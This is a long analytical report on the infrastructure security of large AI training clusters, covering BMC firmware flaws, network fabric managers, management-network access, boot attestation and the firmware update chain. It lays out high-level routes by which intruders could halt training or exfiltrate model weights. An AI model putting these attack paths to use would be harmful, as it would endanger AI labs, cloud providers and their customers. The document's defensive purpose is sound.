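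Most of the findings require a valid login, but Moore reports four ways to get in without one, across three vendors' software. By his count, the new flaws raise the share of devices that an attacker with no password could trivially exploit from about 2% to about 23% on the internet, and from about 8% to about 29% on internal networks.

Moore had outside help and long experience with BMCs, but a crime syndicate at RAND's OC3 level could afford the month of heavy language model use that the work took. Such a group could plausibly find new flaws in the firmware of a particular server model, especially since many vendors publish their firmware for download.

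### The software that large clusters are likely to run

Moore expects OpenBMC to become the common base for these controllers. He lists Supermicro, Dell and NVIDIA among the companies building on it, along with "hyperscaler machines". In September 2026 runZero disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC implements IPMI, in a post also titled *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). Some let attackers bypass the login, and others let them gain higher privileges. Moore traces several of the login flaws to firmware that doesn't correctly track how far a login has progressed, and so accepts a session that hasn't been properly authenticated.

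Besides OpenBMC, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists flaws in products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI, a company whose BMC firmware many server makers use. It warns that the flaws may let an attacker get around the divisions between networks.

Operators can avoid most of IPMI's problems by turning it off and using only Redfish, as Moore advises. It is unclear how many large providers have done so. Redfish and the web software around it have also had serious flaws. In 2026, IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* reported that on some IBM servers running OpenBMC, a user with read-only rights could become an administrator through the web interface.

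The best evidence that attackers use such flaws concerns CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in Redfish on AMI's MegaRAC firmware. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. It let a remote attacker skip the login by making a request appear to come from the host. On June 25 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, the first BMC flaw on that list. NIST's record gives July 16 as CISA's deadline for the fix.

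According to Eclypsium, an attacker could install altered firmware, damage the hardware by raising voltages, or make servers restart endlessly without operators being able to stop them remotely. Neither Eclypsium nor NIST's record names a victim, and no public evidence links the exploitation to an AI cluster.

NVIDIA's research team had already reverse-engineered AMI's firmware, in work it presented in 2023. The team had no source code and worked from an image of a device's memory. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, one of which let an attacker control the BMC without logging in. That exploit was fairly easy to write because the firmware lacked several defenses that have been standard on ordinary computers for years.

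The team also used the BMC's remote console to change the host's start-up settings and open a command line on the host's operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to start, was off on that machine. But the team found that the BMC could write to the chip holding the host's boot settings, and confirmed in a test that it could turn Secure Boot off from the BMC.

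This result qualifies Moore's conclusion that altering a BMC's firmware is difficult and reaching the host from the BMC is more difficult still. NVIDIA's researchers needed no unusual technique for their first route, because the remote console is an ordinary feature. The difficulty of reaching the host probably depends on how the host is configured. It would be much harder if the provider encrypted the disks, protected the start-up settings with a password and checked the boot process from outside the BMC.

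AMI patched the flaws, and NVIDIA issued its own notices so that affected customers could act sooner. The DGX H100 and NVIDIA's other AI servers rely on a BMC for remote management.

AI cloud companies also look for such flaws themselves. Supermicro credits Hoang Bui and CoreWeave's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, with finding a flaw in the BMC firmware of 23 Supermicro boards. GCVE's vulnerability record *CVE-2026-3820* (June 2026) describes the flaw in the same terms.

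An attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC to use this flaw. An administrator can already restart the server and change what it boots, but the flaw could let someone with a stolen password keep control of the BMC permanently, even after the password is changed. Supermicro knew of no malicious use. CoreWeave's red team presumably examined these boards because CoreWeave runs some of them, though neither Supermicro nor GCVE confirms that.

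### Do the largest providers avoid these problems?

The main reason to doubt that all this applies to Rainier or Fairwater is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google design much of their own hardware and keep their BMCs on networks that outsiders can't reach. AWS has published the most specific design. It says its Nitro servers have a security chip between the BMC and the main processor, which lets AWS block the fast connection between the two on production machines. That would make it much harder for a compromised BMC to read host memory. Patel and colleagues found Nitro cards in the Trainium2 server design, so Rainier's servers probably have this protection too, though AWS hasn't confirmed it for that cluster.

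In January 2024, Microsoft told CERT/CC that its BMC implementation "is built on AMI". It was responding to a notice about two flaws in BMC software, one of which affected Microsoft, and said it would take AMI's patch. At least some of Microsoft's servers therefore ran firmware descended from the same code as other companies' servers, rather than fully custom software. That doesn't establish what the Fairwater servers run, and Microsoft may have changed its software since.

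There is less public evidence for Google. Its security researchers found a flaw in OpenBMC in 2021 that received the maximum severity score of 10, which suggests that Google had reason to examine the software closely. Google and Microsoft have each designed chips that check a server's firmware when the server starts. These chips can detect altered firmware, but they don't stop someone from logging in through a flaw in provider-approved firmware.

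Judging by Moore's list, NVIDIA's rack systems, which join dozens of GPUs into one unit, probably run BMC software based on OpenBMC. A provider that buys complete racks from NVIDIA may get the BMC firmware with them, so the custom designs it uses in the rest of its fleet would help less with these racks.

Isolation is the stronger part of the objection, because an attacker on the internet can't use a BMC flaw without first reaching the BMC. But the isolation can't be complete, since the provider's control plane must be able to start, configure and repair thousands of servers. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* points out that GPU clouds often connect their servers through shared management networks, where one compromised BMC could give an attacker a route to others. Moore suggests putting each BMC on its own virtual network to stop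 such an attack from spreading, but accepts that some layouts won't allow it.

The software that is allowed through can also have flaws. NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller automates the management of bare-metal servers, from first setup to retirement. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reported that NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in it in September 2026. The most severe was a credential built into the software, and another was a missing login check on an important function. NVIDIA fixed them in version 2.0. An intruder who took over a system like this might not need a flaw in any BMC, because the system may already hold the credentials for all of them.

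## Who controls the networks inside and around the cluster?

A training cluster has several networks, and different people and programs configure each one. An intruder would have to go through one of these, the management network, to reach a BMC.

### Five networks

The fastest network connects the accelerators within one rack or a pair of racks. NVIDIA's NVLink connects them through switches, whereas Rainier's NeuronLinks run directly from chip to chip. A slower network, which on Rainier is EFA, connects the racks to one another. Patel and colleagues calculated that a chip in an UltraServer can send 25.6 times as much data over NeuronLink as over EFA.

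The front-end network connects the servers to the internet, the job scheduler and storage. Checkpoints travel over it, so it regularly carries complete copies of the weights.

The management network connects to the servers, and Patel and colleagues note that it usually connects to switches, power distribution units and cooling units too. Someone who controlled that equipment could perhaps stop a cluster without logging in to any server.

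Long-distance links, such as Microsoft's AI WAN, connect the sites. The AI WAN also reaches older supercomputers, so a new site may share a network with sites that have older protections.

The table shows the usual division of work on a rented cluster, though contracts may differ.

| Network | What it carries | Who configures it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | Data that accelerators exchange constantly | The provider's fabric manager; the lab may be able to group GPUs through the provider's interface |
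| Between racks | Gradients and other training traffic | The provider, sometimes with the lab |
| Front-end and storage | Training data, checkpoints, scheduling, internet traffic | The lab sets rules for its own virtual network, and the provider's control plane applies them |
| Management | Commands to BMCs, switches, power and cooling equipment | The provider |
| Between sites | Traffic for jobs and data that span sites | The provider |

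### InfiniBand's subnet manager

InfiniBand is a type of network common in scientific supercomputers, and Microsoft's Eagle system used it between servers. Its fabric manager is a program called the subnet manager, which configures the whole network in four steps:

1. It sends management packets outward until it has found every switch, link and network card.
2. It gives each port a local identifier, a short address that is valid only on this network.
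3. It computes routes and writes a forwarding table into every switch.
4. It writes partition keys into each port. Two ports can exchange data only if they belong to the same partition.

The subnet manager then keeps checking the network so it can change routes when a link fails or a technician replaces a server.

A server cannot choose its own partition, even if an intruder has full control of its operating system. NVIDIA explains that the server's port settings are in hardware, and that changing them requires a management key known only to the subnet manager and the InfiniBand chips. NVIDIA also describes the tenants as "cryptographically" separated, which is misleading because a partition key is a 16-bit label in each packet and doesn't encrypt anything.

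NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which operators use to run the subnet manager, now offers three security profiles. The basic one is for networks with a single tenant. The second adds isolation by partition key. The third also protects all the management keys, restricts which devices may join and limits how fast a server can send management packets.

A dedicated cluster has a single tenant, so its operator could reasonably choose the basic profile. An intruder who took over one of the lab's servers would then face fewer obstacles to interfering with the rest of the network. NVIDIA says that customers underuse InfiniBand's security features.

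### NVLink inside the rack

NVLink lets GPUs use one another's memory almost as if it were their own. Two programs manage the newest NVLink switches, according to NVIDIA's guide for eight-GPU servers (2019, revised several times since). The NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA adapted from the InfiniBand subnet manager, writes the switches' routing tables. Fabric Manager sets up routing on the GPUs' side and provides the commands for creating partitions.

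NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* describes a single controller that performs both functions in a GB200 rack, which can join 72 GPUs. NVIDIA says the controller runs on the rack's own switch trays. A provider with hundreds of racks therefore needs another layer of software to direct all the controllers. NVIDIA's product for this is Infrastructure Controller, the bare-metal management system whose flaws the company disclosed in September.

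According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, a tenant first requests a logical partition, which at that point is only a database entry. When the tenant starts a server and assigns its GPUs to that entry, the software creates a real partition on the rack and adds the GPUs. It marks the server as ready only once the rack's actual state matches the database.

By default, the software compares the two every 60 seconds and fully checks each rack about every ten minutes. If an intruder changed a partition directly on a rack's controller, the software would probably reverse the change at the next full check, but if the intruder changed the database instead, the software would apply the change.

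Infrastructure Controller also uses the same login certificates for every rack controller it manages, and operators cannot currently set different ones for individual racks. Where the controllers require such a certificate, anyone with a stolen copy and network access to them could probably change partitions across the site. NVIDIA has tested the software on 556 simulated racks, which would hold about 40,000 GPUs at 72 per rack.

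Microsoft may well use its own software for this job at Fairwater, but that software would need similar access to the racks.

### Ethernet without a fabric manager

Fairwater connects its racks with Ethernet, which has no subnet manager. Traditionally, each Ethernet switch runs a routing protocol to exchange information with its neighbors and work out its own routes.

OpenAI, Microsoft and several chipmakers no longer let switches choose routes in their largest training clusters. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues) describes switches with fixed forwarding tables, which operators write at installation and generally never change. Under the Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) protocol, the sending server's network card chooses each packet's path and writes the sequence of switches into the destination address. The card spreads each transfer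 over more than a hundred paths and stops using any path that loses packets. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) lists Fairwater and Oracle's site in Abilene among the places that use MRC.

No central program computes routes, so an attacker has one fewer system to take over. Fixed tables should also be easier to audit, since almost any later change would be suspicious. But the operator still needs a way to log in to the switches and update SONiC, and each server has a configuration file that its network card uses to build addresses. An attacker who controlled either would have a good deal of power over the network.

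MRC also makes it harder to stop a job by disabling one switch. Araujo and colleagues report that during a run on 75,000 GPUs, a second-tier switch stopped forwarding data. About a quarter of the connections lost packets, but throughput recovered before the switch restarted. Faults closer to the servers did more harm. A glitch in one optical part on a first-tier switch cut the throughput of a 50,000-GPU job by about 25% for a minute. These faults were isolated, but an intruder whose login worked on every switch could disable them all at once, leaving no other paths for the data.

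It is unclear who holds those logins. OpenAI writes that "we" had to reboot four switches during a recent training run, but its engineers wrote the technical paper with Microsoft's, so either company's staff might have done it. OpenAI at least has a large say in how the network works, more than most customers get.

AWS kept an active routing system, SIDR, which monitors its AI networks for failures. Robert Kennedy, who runs AWS's network services, said in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that SIDR can reroute a network with 250,000 links in under half a second. He emphasized that AWS owns every layer of the network, from the fiber to the switches' operating system. AWS therefore almost certainly configures Rainier's network without Anthropic.

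AWS's AI networks differ physically from its ordinary ones. *AWS Replaces Fat-Tree Data Center Networks with Random Graph Theory* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that a new design has become the default for most new AWS data centers without GPUs. But the same software may manage both kinds of network. AWS's summary of a 2023 talk describes a management plane that sits above several network control planes. If it covers both kinds of network, someone who took it over could affect both Rainier and AWS's ordinary customers.

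### What control of a fabric allows

Someone who controlled a fabric manager could easily stop a job by deleting routes or removing servers from the lab's partition. They could also reroute traffic or add their own server to the partition.

Joining a partition doesn't by itself let that server read the accelerators' memory. On InfiniBand and on Ethernet networks like Fairwater's, servers exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's main processor. A program on that machine must first open a region of memory and share the region's address and an access key. MRC supports only writes, so a server can't use it to read another machine's memory.

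NVLink has a similar second barrier, which an intruder would have to get past in addition to the partition. According to NVIDIA, the GPUs' driver software controls which jobs on a rack can export memory to other servers or import it from them.

A bigger concern is that the traffic itself could expose the weights. In a common way of training large models, each GPU fetches the other GPUs' slices of the weights over the network at every step, and ordinary RDMA does not encrypt them. An attacker who could make the switches copy packets might therefore collect weights without reading any GPU's memory.

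MRC offers some protection because it spreads packets across switches, so a second-tier switch carries only a small part of any transfer. A first-tier switch carries more, typically a quarter or an eighth of the traffic for each network card attached to it, because the clusters divide their networks into four or eight parallel parts. The attacker would also need to reassemble the pieces and send a very large amount of data elsewhere unnoticed.

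*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Paasch, 2026) explains that every MRC packet contains the GPU memory address where its data belongs, along with the access key. In principle, an attacker who could both read packets and insert new ones might therefore also be able to alter data and corrupt a training run.

### Flaws in NVIDIA's network software

In August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in UFM. One, in the login checks of UFM's web interface, might let an attacker run code and has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 (CERT.hr, *CVE-2026-24170*, 2026). Another could let a user with few privileges inject code through the plugin interface (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-24169*, 2026). A third is a cryptographic key built into the software (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-24166*, 2026).

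An attacker who could run code in UFM might gain the subnet manager's powers, including assigning partitions. But the first flaw is scored as requiring access to an adjacent network, so isolation would still keep out most people. These flaws also don't affect Fairwater's Ethernet network, because UFM manages InfiniBand.

The flaws in NVIDIA's switch software are more relevant to newer clusters. Araujo and colleagues list Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches, alongside SONiC as software that supports their design. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists a Cumulus flaw in how a switch handles the messages that neighboring devices use to identify themselves. The flaw could let an attacker run code on the switch, perhaps starting from a compromised server cabled to it.

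NVIDIA's August fixes also covered NVOS, the operating system on the NVLink switches of GB300 racks, which Fairwater uses. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) describes how an administrator who had restricted logins to cryptographic keys could accidentally leave another login method open, which was dangerous if nobody had changed the default password. Microsoft may have avoided the problem by changing its passwords.

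### The provider's cards

A lab that rents bare-metal servers controls their operating systems, so it could change any network rules the provider stored there. An intruder who broke into a server could do the same. Providers therefore put the rules on a separate card with its own processor, and the server reaches the network, and often its storage, through that card.

AWS's Nitro cards are an example. Kennedy said the control plane for AWS's virtual networks programs the cards to keep customers apart. According to Patel and colleagues, they also measure traffic for billing. Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Boost, and NVIDIA sells BlueField cards to other providers.

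NVIDIA's first design principle for Infrastructure Controller is that "the machine is untrustworthy". *Network Isolation* says that a server stays on an administrative network and carries no tenant traffic while its configuration is unknown or it is between tenants. The exception is when an operator forcibly deletes a server's record, because by default the software doesn't wait for the server's network card to confirm that it has stopped forwarding the old tenant's traffic.

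These cards protect the provider from its customers more than they protect customers from the provider. AWS says that Nitro's hardware boundaries prevent unauthorized access even by its own administrators. That meaningfully protects customers against a rogue employee, but AWS still writes the cards' firmware and runs the control plane that programs them. An attacker who controlled the control plane might attach a lab's server to a different network or redirect its checkpoints, though the attacker could do little with encrypted checkpoints.

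Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025122912* (2025) describes a flaw in the management interface of BlueField and ConnectX cards that lets a privileged local user run code. The bulletin rates it low severity, presumably because such a user already controls the machine. That reasoning is weaker on a rented server, where the customer may be the privileged user and the card is supposed to be out of the customer's reach.

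On NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin racks, a design called BlueField Astra lets the provider's BlueField card control all network traffic to and from a server, according to NVIDIA. Until recently, these cards did not control the network between racks. The provider sends its rules through a separate management port. The design should strengthen isolation between tenants, but it also gives the management network new influence over training traffic on these servers.

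### Entering the management network

Engineers normally enter a management network through a jump host or an access broker. A jump host is a locked-down server from which staff can open sessions on the machines behind it. An access broker checks an engineer's identity, and often an approval, before opening a session or issuing a temporary credential. The provider's policies determine who may enter and when.

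Providers have practical reasons to use one entry point for many sites. Engineers on call need to fix faults in several regions without traveling, and one entry point is easier to patch and monitor than dozens. Araujo and colleagues write that "very small teams" must manage the networks of several supercomputers, each with thousands of switches. Those teams need credentials that work at more than one site, so an intruder who took over their jump host or broker could reach all of those sites.

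A provider can limit this by requiring a further login at each site, with credentials that don't work elsewhere. NVIDIA designed Infrastructure Controller to run separately at each site, which helps if an attacker takes over one site's copy. However, one copy manages every tenant at a site, which NVIDIA presents as an advantage. A lab that shares a site with other customers would therefore share the controller with them.

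Some of the network segmentation is publicly documented. In NVIDIA's design, access rules block tenant traffic from reaching the management networks. Those rules would stop an intruder on a rented server, but not someone who came in through the provider's staff systems.

There is less detail about the largest clusters. Guthrie's article on Fairwater's design describes the networks within racks, between racks and between sites, but not the management network. Patel and colleagues list what connects to the management network on Trainium2 clusters, but the list doesn't show whether AWS divides that network by customer, building or region. Neither account shows whether an engineer who logs in to repair an ordinary cloud server could use the same session to reach Rainier or Fairwater.

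## How does a server prove that it started with approved firmware?

An intruder who reached the management network could try to install altered firmware on a server. The iLOBleed malware showed that the provider can't rely on what firmware reports about itself, so the provider needs evidence from a part of the server that the intruder hasn't altered.

### Refusing code and recording it

Secure boot stops a server from starting with unapproved software. The root of trust checks the first stage of the start-up software, and each stage then checks the digital signature on the next before running it. Google's *Shielded VM overview* explains that the process halts if a signature is invalid. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides what can run, and an old release with a known flaw still passes unless someone has revoked it.

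Measured boot keeps a record of what ran, without stopping anything. Before each stage hands over control, it computes a hash of the next one, a short number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the software changes. It sends this measurement to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a running summary of the measurements in a register. Software can't write to the register directly. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, it can only read the register or extend it, and extending follows this rule:

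new register value = hash(old register value joined to the measurement)

A real TPM uses a hash such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output, but small numbers can show how the chain works. Suppose the register starts at 0, and the "hash" multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The table compares a start with approved software to one with an altered bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.

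| Stage | Measurement, approved software | Register | Measurement, altered bootloader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | 42 | 042 | 42 | 042 |
| Bootloader | 17 | 319 | 18 | 320 |
| Kernel | 88 | 977 | 88 | 008 |

Changing the bootloader's measurement by 1 changes the final value from 977 to 8, even though the kernel, the core of the operating system, is the same in both cases. An attacker could easily cheat this toy rule by also loading a kernel with a measurement of 57, which would bring the register back to 977. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a kernel. Malicious code that starts late can therefore add to the record, but it can't undo what is already there until the server restarts.

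If the code that takes the first measurement is malicious, it can submit the hash of the approved firmware but run different firmware, and all the later values will look right. Providers therefore leave the first measurement to the root of trust.

### From a record to a signed report

Attestation turns the record into something another computer can check:

1. A verifier, which is a program on another machine, sends the server a random number that it has not used before.
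2. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The server returns the signed report, a log of the individual measurements and a certificate for the key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number. It then recomputes the chain from the log and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of approved software.

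The random number prevents a server from sending an old report from a time when its firmware was still sound.

Microsoft runs its verifier, the Host Attestation Service, in a locked-down part of every Azure cluster. A server must pass its checks before it can handle customer data. The service checks that debugging is off and that Secure Boot is on with the right keys, so it should catch someone turning Secure Boot off from a BMC, as NVIDIA's researchers did. If a server fails, Microsoft blocks all communication with it and investigates.

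Google enforces its firmware requirements through encryption rather than by evaluating a report from each machine. A machine needs a credential to exchange traffic with others in the fleet. Google encrypts this credential so that Titan, its security chip, can decrypt it only if the machine started with the software versions Google specified. A machine with the wrong firmware therefore can't join its cluster or receive jobs.

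The same mechanism lets Google retire flawed software. After fixing a kernel, Google revokes the old credentials and issues new ones that work only with the fixed version. It can do the same for Titan's own firmware. Titan's hardware gives firmware version X the keys for version X and all earlier versions, but not for later ones, so a chip still running the flawed version X can't use a credential tied to version X+1.

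### Checking the other parts of the server

A TPM mainly covers the software that starts the main processor, not the firmware in the server's accelerators, network cards, drives and BMC.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) can fill that gap and also supply the identity checks that Moore found missing from the internal bus. It applies the same steps inside the server. The BMC requests a part's certificate, sends the part a random challenge, and requests signed measurements of its firmware. michaeltien8901's *SPDM Guide* lists GPUs, network cards and storage devices among the parts that a BMC can check this way. The protocol became an international standard in February 2026, when ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*. NVIDIA's newest network card for servers supports version 1.1, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches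 BlueField-4 DPU*, although version 1.4 came out in May 2025.

An intruder who controlled the BMC could make it accept any part, but couldn't forge a part's signature. A verifier outside the server could therefore send its own challenge and check the signed answer, even if the messages passed through the BMC.

In Special Publication 800-193, NIST sets out three duties for a computer's firmware: protection against unauthorized changes, detection of changes that happen anyway, and recovery to a sound state. Secure boot and signed updates mainly protect firmware, and measured boot mainly detects changes, but none of them repairs it. AMI explains that a platform can qualify as "Protected" under the guidelines without being able to restore its firmware fully, but must meet all the requirements to qualify as "Resilient".

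Recovery matters most if an attacker wants to stop a cluster. One threat Google lists is an insider who sends out defective firmware that permanently disables motherboards. Google's latest designs can restore a whole machine from one working Titan chip. Without a similar recovery method, technicians might have to visit every damaged server while the training run is on hold.

### Titan, Cerberus, Nitro and Caliptra

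Titan sits between the flash memory that holds a machine's firmware and the components that run it, including the BMC and the main processor, so it can measure the firmware before those components start. Google's *Titan hardware chip* states that the company also uses Titan on network equipment and other devices in its data centers.

Microsoft said in 2017 that its equivalent, Cerberus, checks firmware on the motherboard and attached devices before start-up and while the server runs. Each chip has a unique identity, and according to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, the certificates for these identities trace back to Microsoft's certificate authority. Suppliers upload signed lists of chip identities to a database, which Microsoft protects with a tamper-evident ledger. Microsoft checks servers against these lists when they arrive and periodically afterward, so it should notice if someone swaps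 a motherboard.

Microsoft has since moved some of this protection into the BMC itself. *Protecting Azure Infrastructure from silicon to systems* (August 2025) describes a Microsoft BMC design called Hydra, with a built-in root of trust that authenticates and measures the BMC's firmware. The post doesn't specify whether Hydra runs the AMI-based software that Microsoft told CERT/CC about in 2024.

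AWS splits the work between the main Nitro card, called the Nitro Controller, and the Nitro Security Chip. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that the controller starts first and checks its own software while the chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset. The controller then checks their firmware before the chip releases them. The chip also prevents the main processors from rewriting firmware when a customer rents the whole machine, so it should block the kind of change that Eclypsium made to IBM's server in 2019.

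Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer can build into a processor, an accelerator or a drive controller, rather than a separate chip. Google says it takes this approach because an attacker with physical access can get around a separate chip by tampering with the slow connection between it and the rest of the board. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) notes that they settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Google uses both approaches, with its separate Titan chip protecting the board and Caliptra protecting the individual chips.

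Caliptra's hardware and firmware designs are public, and outside firms review them, which makes a hidden weakness in the design less likely. But this doesn't prove that a manufacturer built a particular chip from the published design without changing it.

### Which servers and accelerators include Caliptra?

The clearest examples of chips with Caliptra are BMCs and related control chips, not accelerators. In May 2025 ServeTheHome photographed a server module with ASPEED's new AST2700 BMC and reported that the chip includes Caliptra. By June 2026 the AST2700 and three related ASPEED chips all used Caliptra 2.x, according to Magazine Industry USA's *ASPEED and Cupola360 Showcase Integrated Data Center Management*. Many server makers buy ASPEED's controllers, so AI servers may get Caliptra through the BMC whichever accelerators they use.

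Axiado, which makes a competing control chip, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option. Electronics Media reported a demonstration of Axiado's cards in servers with NVIDIA's GB200, but it's unclear whether those cards used Caliptra.

Less evidence is available for accelerators. Google's documentation describes Caliptra as protecting firmware on processors, GPUs and Google's own TPUs, but doesn't name a TPU generation. AMD (2026) listed secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs when it launched its MI400 accelerators, but didn't mention Caliptra. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* describes a new root of trust in AMD's server processors that resists attacks by quantum computers. This is consistent with Caliptra 2.0, but it could equally be AMD's own design.

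Microsoft is similarly vague about where it uses Caliptra. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, reported "broad adoption" but named no products. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) stated that every new Azure server in 2025 has a Microsoft chip for storing encryption keys, but gave no such figure for Caliptra. It is unknown whether Rainier or Fairwater has Caliptra, and a lab that wants it in its cluster would have to ask for it by part number.

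### Who checks the report?

Google, Microsoft and AWS each design the security chip, decide which firmware is acceptable and run the system that checks it. They can tell a customer that the server running its software is sound, but the customer generally can't confirm this independently.

The provider's check still helps protect the customer against an outsider who alters the firmware of one BMC. The server would probably fail the check, and the provider has its own reasons to find the intruder. The check helps much less against someone who controls the verifier or its list of approved firmware, because that person could approve a malicious version.

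They could also remove good versions from the list. A server that fails the check is cut off from the rest of the fleet, so a single bad policy could take many healthy servers out of a training run. Microsoft places a copy of its verifier in each Azure cluster, which may keep a break-in at one copy from spreading to the others. It is unclear whether all the copies take their policy from one source, or whether OpenAI's servers have their own policy.

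Since September 2025, AWS has let customers do part of this check themselves by verifying the software on their EC2 servers, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). A customer prepares a machine image, calculates its expected measurements and compares them with a signed report from the running server. The customer could then withhold the key to its checkpoints until the two match.

However, the report doesn't cover AWS's own firmware. Its measurements come from a virtual TPM that AWS provides, and AWS's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, signs them. Two of the registers would normally cover the earliest boot code, which AWS controls, but according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, they hold constant values so that AWS can update that code safely. Anthropic may therefore be able to confirm that its own image is running on Rainier's servers, but not which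 firmware is running beneath it.

AWS also refers customers to an outside review of Nitro by the security company NCC Group. A review like this is good evidence about the design, but it doesn't show what a particular server loaded when it last started.

The other large providers offer roughly the same or less:

- Google's Shielded VMs compare each start of a virtual machine with an earlier baseline. The firmware they measure is the virtual machine's own, which Google builds.
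- On Azure's confidential virtual machines, Microsoft checks the virtual machine's firmware and then releases its disk keys. The processor signs the underlying report with a key held on the chip, and its manufacturer certifies that key. The report also covers some of the processor's own firmware, so a customer could check that part without relying on Microsoft.
- Oracle comes closest on paper. Oracle's *Introducing Shielded Instances for OCI Compute* tells customers that they can download the boot measurements of bare-metal servers as well as virtual machines. But Oracle's *Shielded Instances* limits measured boot to virtual machines when the operating system is Linux, which AI clusters almost always run.

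None of these services lets an ordinary customer check a BMC's firmware. A lab that rents hundreds of thousands of chips has far more bargaining power, and its contract may include access to the provider's measurements, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such terms.

Engineers at Google and AMD have proposed a way for both a data center's operator and its tenants to install their own identity certificates on devices, separate from the manufacturer's. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes the proposal in a list of talks for an October 2026 hardware conference. The device would create a new key and tie it to its existing identity and measured firmware. A lab could then recognize its own accelerators without relying on the provider's certificate authority. The method is meant to replace separate arrangements for each vendor's devices. It currently uses SPDM's "vendor-defined" messages,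 which let developers add functions that the standard lacks, but the engineers expect version 1.5 of SPDM to include it.

The lab would also need reference values from someone other than the provider. Otherwise it would have a genuine signature on a hash that it couldn't interpret. Microsoft has built a hard-to-alter ledger of approved firmware and plans to let customers operate their own. Independent reviewers could publish the hashes of the firmware they have examined, though a provider might resist letting outsiders study its custom firmware.

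### What a correct measurement can miss

A matching hash confirms that a server loaded the firmware its owner approved, but not that the firmware is safe. In 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in MegaRAC firmware that AMI had released to its customers. A server running that version could have passed attestation until someone removed the version from the approved list. AWS acknowledges that each stage of its boot code must be "functionally correct" as well as valid and unmodified, and it has used mathematical proofs to check parts of the Nitro Controller's software.

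Measurements can also be too coarse to help much with an investigation. In the same conference program, Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense point out that manufacturers sign and measure BMC firmware as one large image. A verifier can tell that the image has changed, but not which of its many software packages is different. They propose measuring each package separately and listing the packages in a public log.

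Measured boot records what a server loaded when it started, but many attacks change only what is in memory afterward. An intruder who exploited a BMC's web interface and never touched its stored firmware wouldn't change the boot measurements. Repeating the attestation every hour wouldn't help, because the TPM would sign the same values each time. Cerberus continues its checks while the server runs, but checking stored firmware doesn't necessarily reveal malicious code that exists only in memory.

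Restarting the server would remove such code and produce new measurements, but a lab in the middle of a training run has good reason to avoid restarts. The BMC may also keep running when the host restarts, so its last measurement could be months older than the host's. Even legitimate updates can make the record out of date. AWS replaces its hypervisor and the software on its Nitro cards while customers' work continues, so the version now running may not be the one AWS measured at start-up.

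## Who can change the firmware, and how has the update chain failed?

If an attacker gets malicious code into an official firmware update, a server's start-up checks will accept it as genuine. Providers can't simply refuse updates, since that would leave known flaws in place. A cluster's security therefore depends partly on everyone who can write, sign or distribute its firmware.

### From source code to a running server

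A server's boot firmware often starts as EDK II, open-source code that the TianoCore project maintains and most hardware makers build on. A firmware company such as AMI may adapt the code and sell it to a server maker. The server maker then adds what its board needs, compiles the firmware and signs it with a private key. The board holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them.

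A large cloud provider may test the firmware image and sign it again with its own key. A provider that designs its own servers may also do the server maker's work. The provider's deployment system then sends the image to a few servers at a time. The host or the BMC installs it, and the new version usually takes effect at the next restart.

| Step | Who usually controls it | What someone would need to substitute code |
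|---|---|---|
| Shared source code | Open-source maintainers | Permission to merge changes, or a harmful change that reviewers miss |
| Adaptation to a board | Firmware company and server maker | Access to their source code or to the machines that compile it |
| Signing | Server maker or component maker | The private key, or permission to submit images for signing |
| Approval | Provider | The provider's own key, or control of its list of approved firmware |
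| Rollout | Provider | Permission to choose a version and the servers that receive it |
| Installation | Provider | An administrator's login, plus a valid signature or a flaw in the signature check |
| Check after restart | Provider | Control of the verifier or its reference values |

Permission to submit firmware images for signing is nearly as useful to an attacker as the signing key. Companies commonly keep the private key in a device that signs images without releasing the key, which makes it hard to copy. But the device can't detect malicious images, so an intruder in the build system can get them signed. The main difference is that the intruder loses this access once the company notices and locks them out, while a stolen key works until every server stops trusting it.

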